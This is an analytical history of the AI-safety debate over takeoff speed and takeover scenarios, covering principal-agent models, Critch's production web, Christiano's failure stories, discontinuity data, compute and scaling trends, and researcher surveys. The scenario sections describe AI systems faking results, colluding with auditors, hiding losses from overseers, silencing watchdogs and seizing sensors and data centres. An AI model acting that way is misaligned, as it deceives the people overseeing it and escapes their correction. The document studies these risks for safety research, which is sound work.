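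Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, quoted this example in his reply, *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*. He objected that the economic models assume somebody can enforce contracts, and human institutions might be unable to enforce them against advanced AI. A young monarch benefits from a brilliant regent only if the courts and the army can make him step down when the monarch comes of age; otherwise the regent is a threat. Hanson agreed that the literature usually doesn't model norms and laws. But he pointed out that economists have models in which a principal with limited rationality hires a perfectly rational agent, and these don't produce huge extra rents.

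One of Armstrong's readers thought Hanson had answered a question about averages, when the real worry was that at least one powerful AI would turn on its principals. If each of 1,000 independent systems has a 0.1% chance of doing so, the average principal has little to fear, but there is a 63% chance that at least one system does it. One such failure may not be enough for a catastrophe, though, and the scenario in Part II requires many systems to fail together.

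In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) reviewed principal-agent models from economics. They found that the models rarely include agents more intelligent than their principals and are very brittle, so the results don't transfer easily to AI. They also thought agency rents were too narrow a measure of what could go wrong. Still, they considered the models the best available way to study how much wealth and influence AI agents might accumulate.

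They also asked Christiano whether his scenario implied extremely high agency rents, and he didn't think so. This fits Part I, where people get richer while losing control. Rents can stay at a constant, modest share of output and still shift power, provided AI systems can keep what they gain. Suppose AI systems receive 10% of output and reinvest all of it, while people reinvest 5% of the remaining 90%. People would then invest 4.5 units for every 10 the AI systems invest. The AI systems would own 69% of the new capital, and people's share of all capital could shrink even as everyone got richer each year.

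Hanson's objection defeats the cruder claim that people must become poorer simply because their agents become cleverer. It also meant that Christiano's side had to explain what is different about AI. Armstrong's answer about enforcement seems to me too quick as a forecast, but he identifies the right gap, because economists have no data on agents that can outmatch the courts as well as their employers. Carlier and Davidson's conclusion persuaded Garfinkel, who had thought the criticism worth exploring, but he still wanted to see more work on the question.

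### The production web

Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* on 31 March 2021. "Multipolar" means that several powerful actors or systems exist at once. He wanted to describe scenarios in which AI leads to human extinction without any single person, company or machine causing it.

In his main scenario, the production web, companies start selling software that advises managers, and managers find that it can do almost all of their work. Firms that don't automate fall behind. The most automated firms negotiate faster, so they trade more and more with one another, until they no longer need anything from other firms. Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced all their human workers, who leave with generous payments. Everyone else gets plenty of cheap goods. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies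 are serving people or appeasing them, and it is hard to bring a legal case against firms that are so good for consumers. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies' facilities, which are also well defended. The companies keep using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until humans can no longer survive.

Critch then changed the details of the story but kept the ending. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports. Companies move to countries with looser rules, which boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose significance. He compared this to a group walking to a restaurant. If someone wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, and it makes little difference who walks in front. Stopping or aligning one company would be like distracting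 one walker. He therefore wanted researchers to work on reducing competitive pressure as well as on aligning individual systems.

He also wrote a fast version, the flash economy, in which there are a handful of automated trading organisations on day 30, and by day 150 they have deals with almost every major company. In the second year they start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories.

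In the comments, Christiano asked why the shareholders do so badly. He considered it a standard case of misalignment if an automated chief executive keeps its board happy from day to day while drifting from what the board really wants. Critch saw alignment as a matter of degree. He thought each system could be aligned well enough for its board to keep it running, given what competitors were doing, and the small shortfalls would add up.

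Christiano also doubted that looking after people would be a serious handicap. He estimated that if most of the world reinvested 99% of its income and one group reinvested only 95%, the group's share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. The loss is smaller in a simple calculation that assumes wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction reinvested. The group's wealth then grows by a factor of 10,000^(95/99), or about 6,900, and its share falls by less than a third.

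Critch replied that rivals would copy whichever part of a society cared most about production, and that these parts would cooperate with one another better than the societies they came from. Christiano didn't see why an American manufacturer would share its methods with a Chinese one when it could profit from them. Another commenter argued that a few governments control most of the world economy and have regulated companies and invaded small countries over threats much smaller than extinction. The commenter also argued that honest AI advisers would warn these governments' leaders in time. Critch still put the chance that a race between cultures ends in extinction this century at 10% or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single system at no more than about 3%.

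The production web is hard to believe if every major government has a capable, honest AI adviser, so it seems to require a failure of alignment as well as a failure to cooperate. Critch's "flash war" is a better argument that cooperation matters independently of alignment. In that scenario, two countries set up automatic retaliation and one system malfunctions, which could kill everyone even if no AI had the wrong goals.

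### A world that keeps fixing things

A week after Critch's post, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which he had written a few months earlier. In this story people repeatedly fix the early faults, which is the most direct answer to the question of why people don't fix them.

AI systems run factories, design weapons and manage investments, and people soon can't follow the details, so they judge the systems by results. Some of the results turn out to be fake. An AI financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report false earnings. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city and corrupt the communications to hide the loss. Developers have a straightforward fix each time. They penalise the adviser when the fraud eventually comes out, correct the audit and penalise the factory, and check the city by satellite.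 The systems learn that a trick doesn't help them if someone will discover it a year later.

Later, drones can rob and kidnap people without being traced to their owners. New rules and surveillance solve this too, although people don't understand how they work. Everyone can see that the cities are safe, and people are healthier, better educated and happier by every measure they have. A country that stopped the machines on its own would become militarily irrelevant.

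By this stage, machines have built the cameras, the communications and the systems that check them. People train AI watchdogs to look for hidden dangers, but they can't tell real warnings from invented ones, so they begin to ignore them all. The systems have learned to prevent any problem from being reported. Eventually the easiest way to do that is to seize the sensors and data centres, feed in good news forever, and stop or kill anyone who interferes.

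Christiano did not present this story as his main expectation. In it, alignment is somewhat harder, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse than he expected. He put the story at around the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. He also thought a messier world was likely, with AI committing fraud everywhere and the means of correcting it breaking down much earlier. The story's world takes about three years to go from "kind of weird" to the final stage, which felt a bit fast to him. His own guess was between 3 and 30 years. He thought a much slower takeoff would be significantly less scary, because people would have time to solve the problems.

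Given that admission, takeoff speed can still matter. The story supports only the conclusion that a few years of visible progress and competent repairs may not be enough if every repair just improves people's ability to notice bad results afterwards.

### What the scenarios assume

In September 2021 Sam Clarke and Sammy Martin compared seven takeover scenarios. They distinguished failures of outer alignment, in which the training objective rewards something other than what people want, from failures of inner alignment, in which the system acquires a goal that doesn't match the training objective.

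| Scenario | Sudden jump in capability? | How many systems take over | Type of alignment failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Brain in a box", the classic fast takeoff | Yes | One | Outer or inner |
| Critch's flash economy | Yes | Many | Outer |
| Critch's production web | No | Many | Outer |
| Christiano's Part I | No | Many | Outer |
| Christiano's story of repeated repairs | No | Many | Outer |
| Christiano's Part II | No | Many | Inner |
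| Kokotajlo's soft takeoff with a decisive lead | No | One | Outer or inner |

The table omits Drexler's AI services because he was not describing a takeover. It also shows that the speed of takeoff alone determines little about the outcome, since gradual progress can end with one system in charge or many, and with either kind of alignment failure. Researchers did not settle on one of these scenarios, and respondents to a survey that year considered none of the leading takeover scenarios clearly more likely than the others.

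Clarke and Martin compared the training objective to a window through which an AI system sees the world. In Part I the window is wide, so the world has to keep looking good in many respects, and they gave perhaps even odds that the systems would leave some humans alone. In the story of repeated repairs the window is narrower and easier to fool. In the production web it shows little except output, so keeping people alive eventually gets in the way. With a worse objective, people lose control sooner but are likely to see more accidents beforehand.

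In a follow-up post, written with Clarke's help, Martin observed that a fast takeoff scenario requires extremely capable AI but very little explanation of human behaviour, since people have no time to react. In a slow takeoff scenario, the AI can be less capable because people have already put it in charge of factories and weapons, but the scenario has to include a reason why so many people keep deploying dangerous systems for years. Martin thought it unrealistic that they would keep doing so through a series of worsening disasters. He compared this to an alternative history in which countries used nuclear weapons in every war from the moment they had them.

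The scenarios are too loosely described to show exactly how much competitive pressure they need, and opposite readings of the same story can both make sense. In their first post, Clarke and Martin thought the story of repeated repairs probably needed stronger pressure than Part I, to explain why nobody solves the problem in time. In the follow-up, Martin wrote that it needed weaker pressure, because people in the story cooperate so much on repairs.

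Gradualists' scenarios thus no longer depended on AI leaping ahead, but they did depend on companies and governments continuing to delegate to AI when they had reasons to stop. The scenario in Part I assumes the least about the AI systems, which never have to seize control because people keep giving them more of it. Jan Kulveit and colleagues later developed this idea most fully in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argued that economies, cultures and states have served people partly because they depended on people's work and support, and that even step-by-step progress in AI could remove that dependence.

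## Evidence from past technologies, compute and scaling, 2018–2022

Most of the failure scenarios assumed gradual progress. Researchers could look for evidence of it in how often other technologies had advanced in sudden jumps, how quickly AI developers were adding computing power and, from 2020, how language models improved as they got larger. Nearly all of this evidence appeared after Christiano and AI Impacts had made their case in February 2018, so it may help explain why others came to agree with them, but not how they reached the view themselves.

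### How AI Impacts measured a jump

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) started three years before the February 2018 posts, but the main results came out only in April 2020.

AI Impacts began with about ninety suggestions of technologies whose progress might have jumped. The suggestions came from questions on Facebook and Quora, people hoping to win a bounty, and an image search for graphs with abrupt rises. For each one it investigated, AI Impacts looked for a measure with usable historical data, such as the pounds of cotton one person could clean in a day. It ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas and left around fifty suggestions unexamined or unfinished. Because it had searched for jumps, the frequency it found doesn't measure how common they are in technology as a whole, and AI Impacts described that frequency as a loose upper bound.

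AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains how the researchers expressed the size of a jump in years. They calculated how long the new record would have taken at the rate of progress up to the previous record, then subtracted the time that had actually passed. Korzekwa (2020), in *Description vs simulated prediction*, gave the example of suspension bridges. The longest span grew from 176 metres in 1826 to 564 metres in 1929, or 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge beat the record by more than 500 metres. At the old rate, 500 metres would have taken about 132 years, and only two had passed, so the bridge came about 130 years early.

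AI Impacts called a jump of ten to a hundred years "moderate" and anything bigger "large". It called a jump "robust" if a researcher judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new record to stand out.

The size of a jump depends heavily on the curve a researcher fits. If the bridge record had been growing by a fixed percentage instead of a fixed length, the same 500 metres would be a moderate jump, only about 54 years early. The SS Great Eastern, an 1858 steamship that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, was some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But warships of the period seem to have been growing hyperbolically, and against that curve the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early. Christiano expected the economy to grow hyperbolically, so someone who fitted an exponential to it could record repeated jumps during a slow takeoff.

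The scale also doesn't match his definition of takeoff. If world output went straight from 3% annual growth to doubling in a year, that would be about as clear a fast takeoff as his definition allows. But that year would contain 23 years of growth at the earlier rate, so AI Impacts' method would give a discontinuity of 22 years, far short of "large".

### Ten large jumps

In April 2020 Grace, in *Discontinuous progress in history*, listed ten events that had caused large, robust jumps:

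| Event | What jumped | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of man-made objects | 227 |
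| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

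Another five events caused moderate, robust jumps, and 48 more departed from trends too noisy or too short for the departure to mean much.

Some of the ten mattered very little. The Great Eastern lost money for years. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words and failed after about a month. A ship would have been faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words.

Grace's findings partly support Christiano, who expected smooth progress on whatever people were working hardest to improve. She found that discontinuities were concentrated in the features of products, such as the size of ships. Trends in such features averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for all the others. But only three of the 38 trends measured something close to overall value. Those three had no discontinuities, though Grace warned that they were especially hard to measure, so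 she could easily have missed some.

Only two of the trends concerned AI, and neither contained a jump of ten years. One was computer chess, with data from 1984 to 2018. The other was image recognition, where AlexNet, the neural network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the earlier trend. This was hardly a test, because the researchers had just two years of earlier competition results to compare AlexNet with.

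The 1919 flight is more instructive, because nothing about aeroplanes had changed suddenly. In 1903 the Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at up to about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships. Aeroplanes then got faster every year without affecting the transatlantic record, because none could fly the 1,600 miles required. When one could, in 1919, it crossed about four times as fast as the best liner. Grace noted that intercontinental missiles followed the same pattern, and that someone watching the speed of rockets could have predicted the jump.

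Similarly, AI might improve steadily at every skill and still change some part of the world abruptly when it can first do a whole job without help. Christiano usually replies that people will find uses for AI before it reaches that point. People did find uses for early aeroplanes, including in the First World War, but the record for crossing the Atlantic still jumped in 1919.

### Why people read the same data both ways

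Grace concluded that large jumps were "more common than I thought previously (though still not that common)". Her study was the fullest evidence on the question, and it moved her slightly away from the gradualists' position. On a 2018 web page, AI Impacts had answered several arguments for a jump in AI by pointing out that jumps were rare. AI Impacts last updated the page six weeks after Grace's post, and still described the base rate of jumps as extremely low.

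Both descriptions fit the data. The trends had about a 0.1% chance per year of a large, robust jump, or about 2% over twenty years. But 32% of the trends had at least one such jump, and about 14% of all the progress in a trend came from these jumps. Someone estimating the chance that AI will jump in the next twenty years might start from 2%, while someone estimating the chance that AI will pass the human level during a jump, whenever that happens, might start from 14%. Both figures are probably too high for an ordinary technology because of how the trends were selected.

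Later in 2020, in *A prior for technological discontinuities*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to remove the selection effect. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors had presumably not been thinking about jumps, and judged each one after brief reading. He thought 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have one, and 18 probably didn't. He called 12 of the discontinuities big and guessed about a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, leaving roughly one technology in ten. He then raised the figure for AI to 30%, with a 2% chance per year if AI is the kind of technology that jumps, and said he had not done this in a principled way. Over twenty years, his numbers give about a 10% chance, five times what AI Impacts' yearly rate gives.

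One commenter objected to the whole exercise, arguing that a historian with enough archives and hindsight can find some measure on which almost anything was continuous, including the industrial revolution. The commenter thought it more useful to ask whether a change was sudden for the people who had to respond to it. European ships may have grown steadily in the records of European shipyards, but their arrival was still sudden for the Aztecs. Sempere answered that he had not looked for smooth measures and had found big jumps in a quarter of his cases. This defends his count, but the commenter was right that safety researchers mostly care about warning time, and a trend that only a few specialists follow gives everyone else very little warning.

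AI Impacts usually measures discontinuities in units of ten years, which is also too coarse for a field that moves as fast as AI. Another commenter imagined a secret American project that had spent a trillion dollars on AI, 10,000 times as much as the largest known projects, which cost about $100 million. At the rate training runs had been growing since 2012, the secret project would be slightly less than four years ahead of the trend, too little to count as even a moderate discontinuity.

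Grace's results therefore reasonably support someone who already thought a jump in AI unlikely, at perhaps 10 or 15%, but they are weak grounds for ignoring the possibility. Readers don't seem to have remembered them that precisely. One reader remembered the post as showing that jumps hardly ever happen, with nuclear weapons as a doubtful exception, and was surprised by how many it contained when he or she returned to it about two years later. If others made the same mistake, the study may have helped the gradual view more than its contents justified. The study came too late to have convinced Shah, who had been giving his opinion in public since 2019.

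### The growth of computing power

In May 2018, three months after Christiano's essay, OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) provided evidence specific to AI. It reported that the computation used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. If computation had doubled every two years, as Moore's law suggests, it would have grown only sevenfold over the same period. The first version of *AI and compute* gave a doubling time of 3.5 months, which also appears in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018).

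OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the analysis behind these figures, explains how the researchers estimated training compute. Where they could, they counted the arithmetic operations in a training run. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time, usually assuming that the chips did useful work for a third of that time. A petaflop/s-day is the number of operations a machine does in a day at a million billion operations a second. For AlexNet, which was trained on two chips for five or six days, the first method gives 0.0054 petaflop/s-days and the second gives 0.0058. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which is accurate enough to measure a 300,000-fold change.

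Most of the growth came from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. Shah cited the trend in *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* when he argued that the importance of computing power favours a continuous takeoff.

The argument depends on computing power being the main cause of progress, which OpenAI's data could not establish. Its researchers had picked well-known results that used a lot of computation, and they also listed important results that had used very little. *Attention Is All You Need*, one of the papers on that list, introduced the transformer in 2017, the network design used in GPT-3 and most later language models. The paper's training run took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about 1/20,000 of what AlphaGo Zero's took. OpenAI also observed that more computation often complements better algorithms. If so, an insight that came late, when more computing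 power was available, could lead to more abrupt progress, as Ngo later argued.

Computing power also has to keep growing steadily, but its growth rate has changed sharply before. OpenAI later extended the data back to 1959 and found that computation had doubled about every two years until 2012, when the doubling time fell to 3.4 months. An extrapolation made in 2011 would soon have been badly wrong. In Grace's data, 15 trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity.

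Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, argued that the new, faster growth in computation could not last long. He estimated that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million and that, even with cheaper chips, the cost of the largest experiment was growing tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. At that rate, the largest experiment would cost $20 billion within about four years, about as much as Amazon or Google then spent on all research and development in a year. It would cost $200 billion, or 1% of American GDP, in five or six years. Much cheaper specialised hardware might extend the trend by another three or four years. The growth did slow. A larger sample of systems, with data up to 2022, gives a doubling time of nearly six months since 2012, or about fourfold growth a year rather than elevenfold.

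Carey's calculations also show that a smooth trend can be fast. Using a middling estimate of the computation needed to simulate a human brain, he found that another three and a half years of the 2018 trend would have been enough to simulate one for eighteen years, the length of a childhood. He did not claim that this would produce human-level AI, since today's systems learn more slowly than people. But the data that made a jump look less likely also suggested that powerful AI might come soon.

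Shah considered the objection that current methods might lack something essential, such as causal reasoning, that no amount of computation would supply. He answered that some neural network could presumably have the missing ability, so the question is how large the network must be and how long training will take to find it. This is a good answer to someone who thinks deep learning will stall, but it leaves open whether the ability will arrive gradually as networks grow or all at once at some size.

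### Scaling laws and GPT-3

Researchers got much better data on this in January 2020, when Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Its loss measures how badly it does this. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. Kaplan and his colleagues trained many models of different sizes and found that the loss followed a power law:

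L(x) = (x_c / x)^α

Here x can be the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), the amount of training text or the amount of computation, as long as the other two aren't limiting performance. The constants x_c and α come from fitting the curve to the data. For computation, α was about 0.05, so ten times as much computation multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. Each further tenfold increase cuts the loss by another 11%. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

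OpenAI released GPT-3 four months later, and its loss was close to what the curve predicted. The model had 175 billion parameters, compared with 17 billion for the previous largest, Microsoft's Turing NLG, and 1.5 billion for GPT-2, from 2019.

Sempere had mentioned in passing that GPT-3 was perhaps a discontinuity, and his readers argued about it. One thought it was almost a textbook case of continuous progress, since OpenAI had noticed a law, bet that it would continue to hold, and been right. Another replied that the classification should depend only on how far a model beat the previous best and how soon, not on the developer's reasons for building it. A third was struck that OpenAI had spent more money and built a much larger model sooner than expected.

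AI Impacts' method can be roughly applied to model size. Turing NLG was eleven times as large as GPT-2 and came out about a year later. At that rate, the next tenfold increase would have taken eleven to twelve months, but GPT-3 arrived after about four, making it seven or eight months early. That is a noticeable acceleration in a fast-moving field, but far less than ten years.

Kokotajlo's concern about the choice of measure also applies here. A commenter observed that GPT-3's loss might be right on trend even if the model was a jump in reasoning, common sense or writing code, and that a jump in any strategically important ability would count. The commenter didn't think GPT-3 was such a jump, but the general point is correct.

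The loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose one word in 10,000 is the answer to a sum. A model could go from guessing those answers to getting every one right, and the average would barely change.

Many tasks also require a whole series of steps to be right. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it gets all ten right with probability p^10:

| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting ten right in a row |
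|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A test that scores only the final answer will show almost no progress for a long time and then a rapid rise, even though the model is improving steadily at each step. GPT-3's arithmetic results show roughly this pattern. The second-largest version, with 13 billion parameters, solved two-digit additions and subtractions only about half the time, while the full model solved almost all of them.

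Scaling laws probably strengthened the gradual view after 2020, especially among people new to the subject. They let researchers plot the claim that progress comes from scale and that scale is predictable. But Christiano and Shah had both taken their positions by 2019, so neither needed the scaling laws to reach them.

In March 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the details of the original formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They showed that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, beat its earlier Gopher, with 280 billion, using about the same computation. Under the corrected law, loss still fell smoothly as computation increased, but a better balance of model size and training text had improved performance without extra computing power. The argument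 from computing power tends to leave out this kind of progress.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (June 2022), Jason Wei and colleagues, mainly at Google, collected cases that looked like evidence against smooth progress. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. On dozens of tasks, including arithmetic and answering questions in Persian, models scored near zero or no better than chance until they reached a certain size, then improved steeply.

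Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in April 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*. They argued that the steep rise usually came from how the tests were scored. More than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model ranks the correct option first. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits it got wrong, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also made ordinary image-recognition networks appear to gain emergent abilities by scoring them more harshly.

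This explains many cases, but perhaps not all. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted test results against a model's loss instead of its size. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain value, even when the scoring gave partial credit.

Even where the scoring fully explains an apparent jump in ability, a smooth curve under a more lenient rule mainly helps forecasters, who can use it to see the ability coming. It is less reassuring to the people affected, because adoption may still be sudden. A company that wants its accounts added up can't use a total with only most of the digits right, so it may well wait until the system gets them all right and then adopt it quickly. The exact-match score is closer to Christiano's second premise, which is about how much impact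 a slightly worse AI would have.

He can still reasonably reply that impact depends on thousands of tasks combined. If each task becomes possible at a different scale, total impact can rise smoothly even though models gain each ability abruptly. For the total to jump, many important tasks would have to become possible at nearly the same time. Shah expected something like that near the human level, since he thought most tasks depend on the same few abilities. The tests in the emergence dispute scored one task at a time, on models well below that level, so they could not show whether Shah was right.

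## What surveys of safety researchers found, 2020–2021

By 2020, gradualists could point to historical data, computing trends and scaling laws, but nobody had counted how many safety researchers they had convinced. People usually relied on impressions from forums or conversations with colleagues. Two surveys of the field came out in 2021. Their organisers asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe and what kind it would be. They did not ask how fast takeoff would be, so the results are only indirect evidence of researchers' views on it.

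### Five scenarios and "other"

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) reported the views of 75 researchers in AI safety and governance. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent the survey to 135 people in August 2020 and published a short version of the results in June 2021. The people they invited came from at least a dozen organisations, including MIRI, CHAI, AI Impacts and the Future of Humanity Institute, and also included some independent researchers.

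Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then estimate how likely each of five scenarios was to be the one that had happened. In the scenario called "Superintelligence", a single hostile system quickly becomes capable of dominating the world. The other four were the two parts of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, a war made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse. A further option covered anything else.

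The median probabilities for the five scenarios were similar, between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. For "Superintelligence", a quarter of respondents gave 5% or less and a quarter gave 20% or more. The median respondent assigned a total of 50% to the three scenarios with misaligned AI.

Respondents disagreed a lot, even though the medians were similar. Most of them (64%) gave 10% or less to at least three of the scenarios, whereas an even spread would have given each option about 17%. Every scenario also had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. Answers for "Superintelligence" were on average 13 percentage points away from the mean, compared with about 28 points if respondents had split into six equal groups, each certain of a different option.

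Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (picked at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds on a fair die). Some described their "other" scenarios in comments, and most of those scenarios had never appeared in public.

Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* discussed the longer, unpublished version. People in policy tended to assign slightly more probability to war and misuse, while people in technical work tended to assign slightly more to alignment failures. The differences were around 10% versus 15%. The post's author was surprised that war and misuse didn't score much higher than the more speculative scenarios, and concluded that the field's worries had diversified over the previous few years.

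By August 2020, the scenario that had made the field famous was one of several, and a typical respondent gave it only about a tenth of the probability of catastrophe. The share of catastrophes that a scenario causes depends on how dangerous it is as well as how likely it is, so this result doesn't show that respondents thought a fast takeoff unlikely. Shah had put the risk at roughly 70% in a sudden takeoff and 10% in a gradual one. With those figures, sudden takeoffs would need a probability below 2% to cause only a tenth of catastrophes, and Shah himself gave them at least 5%. Raising the gradual risk to 20%, to account for war and misuse, increases the required probability only to about 3%.

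Perhaps respondents thought a jump much less likely than Shah did, or thought it less dangerous. They may also have put some fast-takeoff catastrophes under other headings. A terrorist using a suddenly superhuman system fits "misuse" at least as well as "Superintelligence", and several systems that take over together within a week don't fit the latter's description of a single system. Replying to a reader, one of the organisers acknowledged problems with overlap between the scenarios and advised taking the results of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* "with a grain of salt".

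### The 69%

Clarke and colleagues also found that 69% of respondents had lowered their probability for "Superintelligence" since their first year in the field. This is the closest thing to a measurement of the shift, but it is not the share of researchers who had given up on fast takeoff. Clarke and colleagues warned that respondents might have come to think other catastrophes would happen first, without finding a fast takeoff any less plausible.

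For example, suppose a researcher has always thought there is a 30% chance of a fast takeoff if no other AI catastrophe comes first, and a 50% chance that a fast takeoff ends with one hostile system in control. In the first year, the researcher puts the chance of another AI catastrophe coming first at only 5%. After some years of reading about war, misuse and Christiano's scenarios, the researcher raises that to 20%.

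| The researcher's estimate | First year | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff, if nothing else comes first | 30% | 30% |
| Takeover by one system, if takeoff is fast | 50% | 50% |
| Another AI catastrophe comes first | 5% | 20% |
| Overall chance of "Superintelligence" | 14% | 12% |
| Its share of all AI catastrophes | 74% | 38% |

This researcher would count towards the 69% whether respondents compared overall chances or shares, despite never having changed their mind about takeoff. Many real respondents were probably in a similar position. Clarke and colleagues pointed out that almost all the rival scenarios had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. Someone who entered the field in 2014 would have had few scenarios to assign probability to besides the one described by Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

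"Superintelligence" also combines several claims. A single system has to have hostile goals and quickly become strong enough to take over completely. A researcher whom Hanson had persuaded that rivals would keep pace, or who had become more hopeful about alignment, would lower the estimate while still expecting the same speed.

The 69% is still some evidence that views about takeoff changed. Speed was one of the scenario's conditions, and Christiano, Grace and Shah had spent two years publicly arguing against that one, so they had probably influenced some respondents. But the figure does not measure how far anyone moved, since a fall from 80% to 10% counts the same as a fall from 12% to 11%. It relies on people remembering what they used to believe. It also combines people who had been in the field for a decade with people who had joined a year earlier, so it cannot show whether the change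 came before or after February 2018.

### Bensinger's two questions

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent a shorter survey to about 117 people, most of them at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, CHAI, Bostrom's institute or Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. He got 44 replies.

Bensinger asked how likely it was that the future would turn out drastically less valuable than it could have been, first because people had not done enough technical safety research, and then because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%, and the means were about 30% and 40%. Individual answers ran from 2% to 98%. The differences between organisations were large, as the answers to the second question show:

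| Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 80% | 70% |
| OpenAI | 21% | 26% |
| No affiliation given | 45% | 35% |
| All except MIRI and those with no affiliation given | 28% | 26% |

Only five respondents said they worked at MIRI, so its row is a rough guide to what its staff thought.

Neither question mentioned takeoff. The high risk estimates from MIRI, the organization most associated with the fast-takeoff view, don't establish that its respondents expected a jump, because people can be very worried without expecting one. Shlegeris, who worked at MIRI in 2020, had put the total risk at 50% while giving gradual takeoff a probability of about 70%.

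In the comments, one respondent, who gave 10% and 5%, listed the production web among possible coordination failures less than two months after Critch had published it, a sign that new scenarios were spreading quickly. Another, who gave 98% and 96%, still held something very like the old scenario, writing of "instant death and empty optimizers producing paperclips".

Bensinger also compared the results with his 2017 guess that at least 80% of the safety researchers at MIRI, Bostrom's institute, CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind would give more than a 10% chance to a disaster caused by unsolved technical problems. In 2021, 11 of the 19 respondents from those organisations who did technical or strategy work (58%) gave a chance that high. He thought the gap partly reflected changes in the field since 2017, but also that his original guess had probably been too high. Without a 2017 survey for comparison,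 we can't tell how much each contributed. The prediction was also about total risk, and gradual takeoff is only one of the things that could have lowered researchers' estimates of it.

The two surveys disagree, which should make readers cautious about both. Clarke and colleagues also asked for the total probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI, and the median answer was 10% and the mean 23%. Their definition included war and misuse, which Bensinger's second question left out, so their figures should have been higher than his.

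The two surveys' results differed partly because of who replied. Of the 43 people who told Clarke and colleagues where they worked, one was at MIRI, compared with five of 27 in Bensinger's survey. If MIRI's staff average 80% and everyone else 28%, the larger share of MIRI staff alone would raise Bensinger's mean by about eight points, roughly half the gap. Bensinger also noticed that Clarke and colleagues had offered fourteen possible answers below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have led respondents to think low numbers were normal. Respondents to his own survey could have given higher numbers because they knew that a pessimist from MIRI was running it.

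The sample included almost no MIRI staff, which also matters for the 69% figure because they were the people least likely to have moved away from "Superintelligence".

### Machine-learning researchers and the intelligence explosion

Surveys of ordinary machine-learning researchers contain more direct questions about speed, which their organisers repeated. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) described a 2016 survey answered by 352 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences. Grace and others put almost all the same questions to a new group of authors for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) and got 738 responses, some partial.

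Respondents had to assume that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Random subsets of them then estimated what would follow:

| What happens after that point | Median, 2016 | Median, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology improves dramatically faster (e.g. tenfold) within two years | 20% | 20% |
| The same within thirty years | 80% | 80% |
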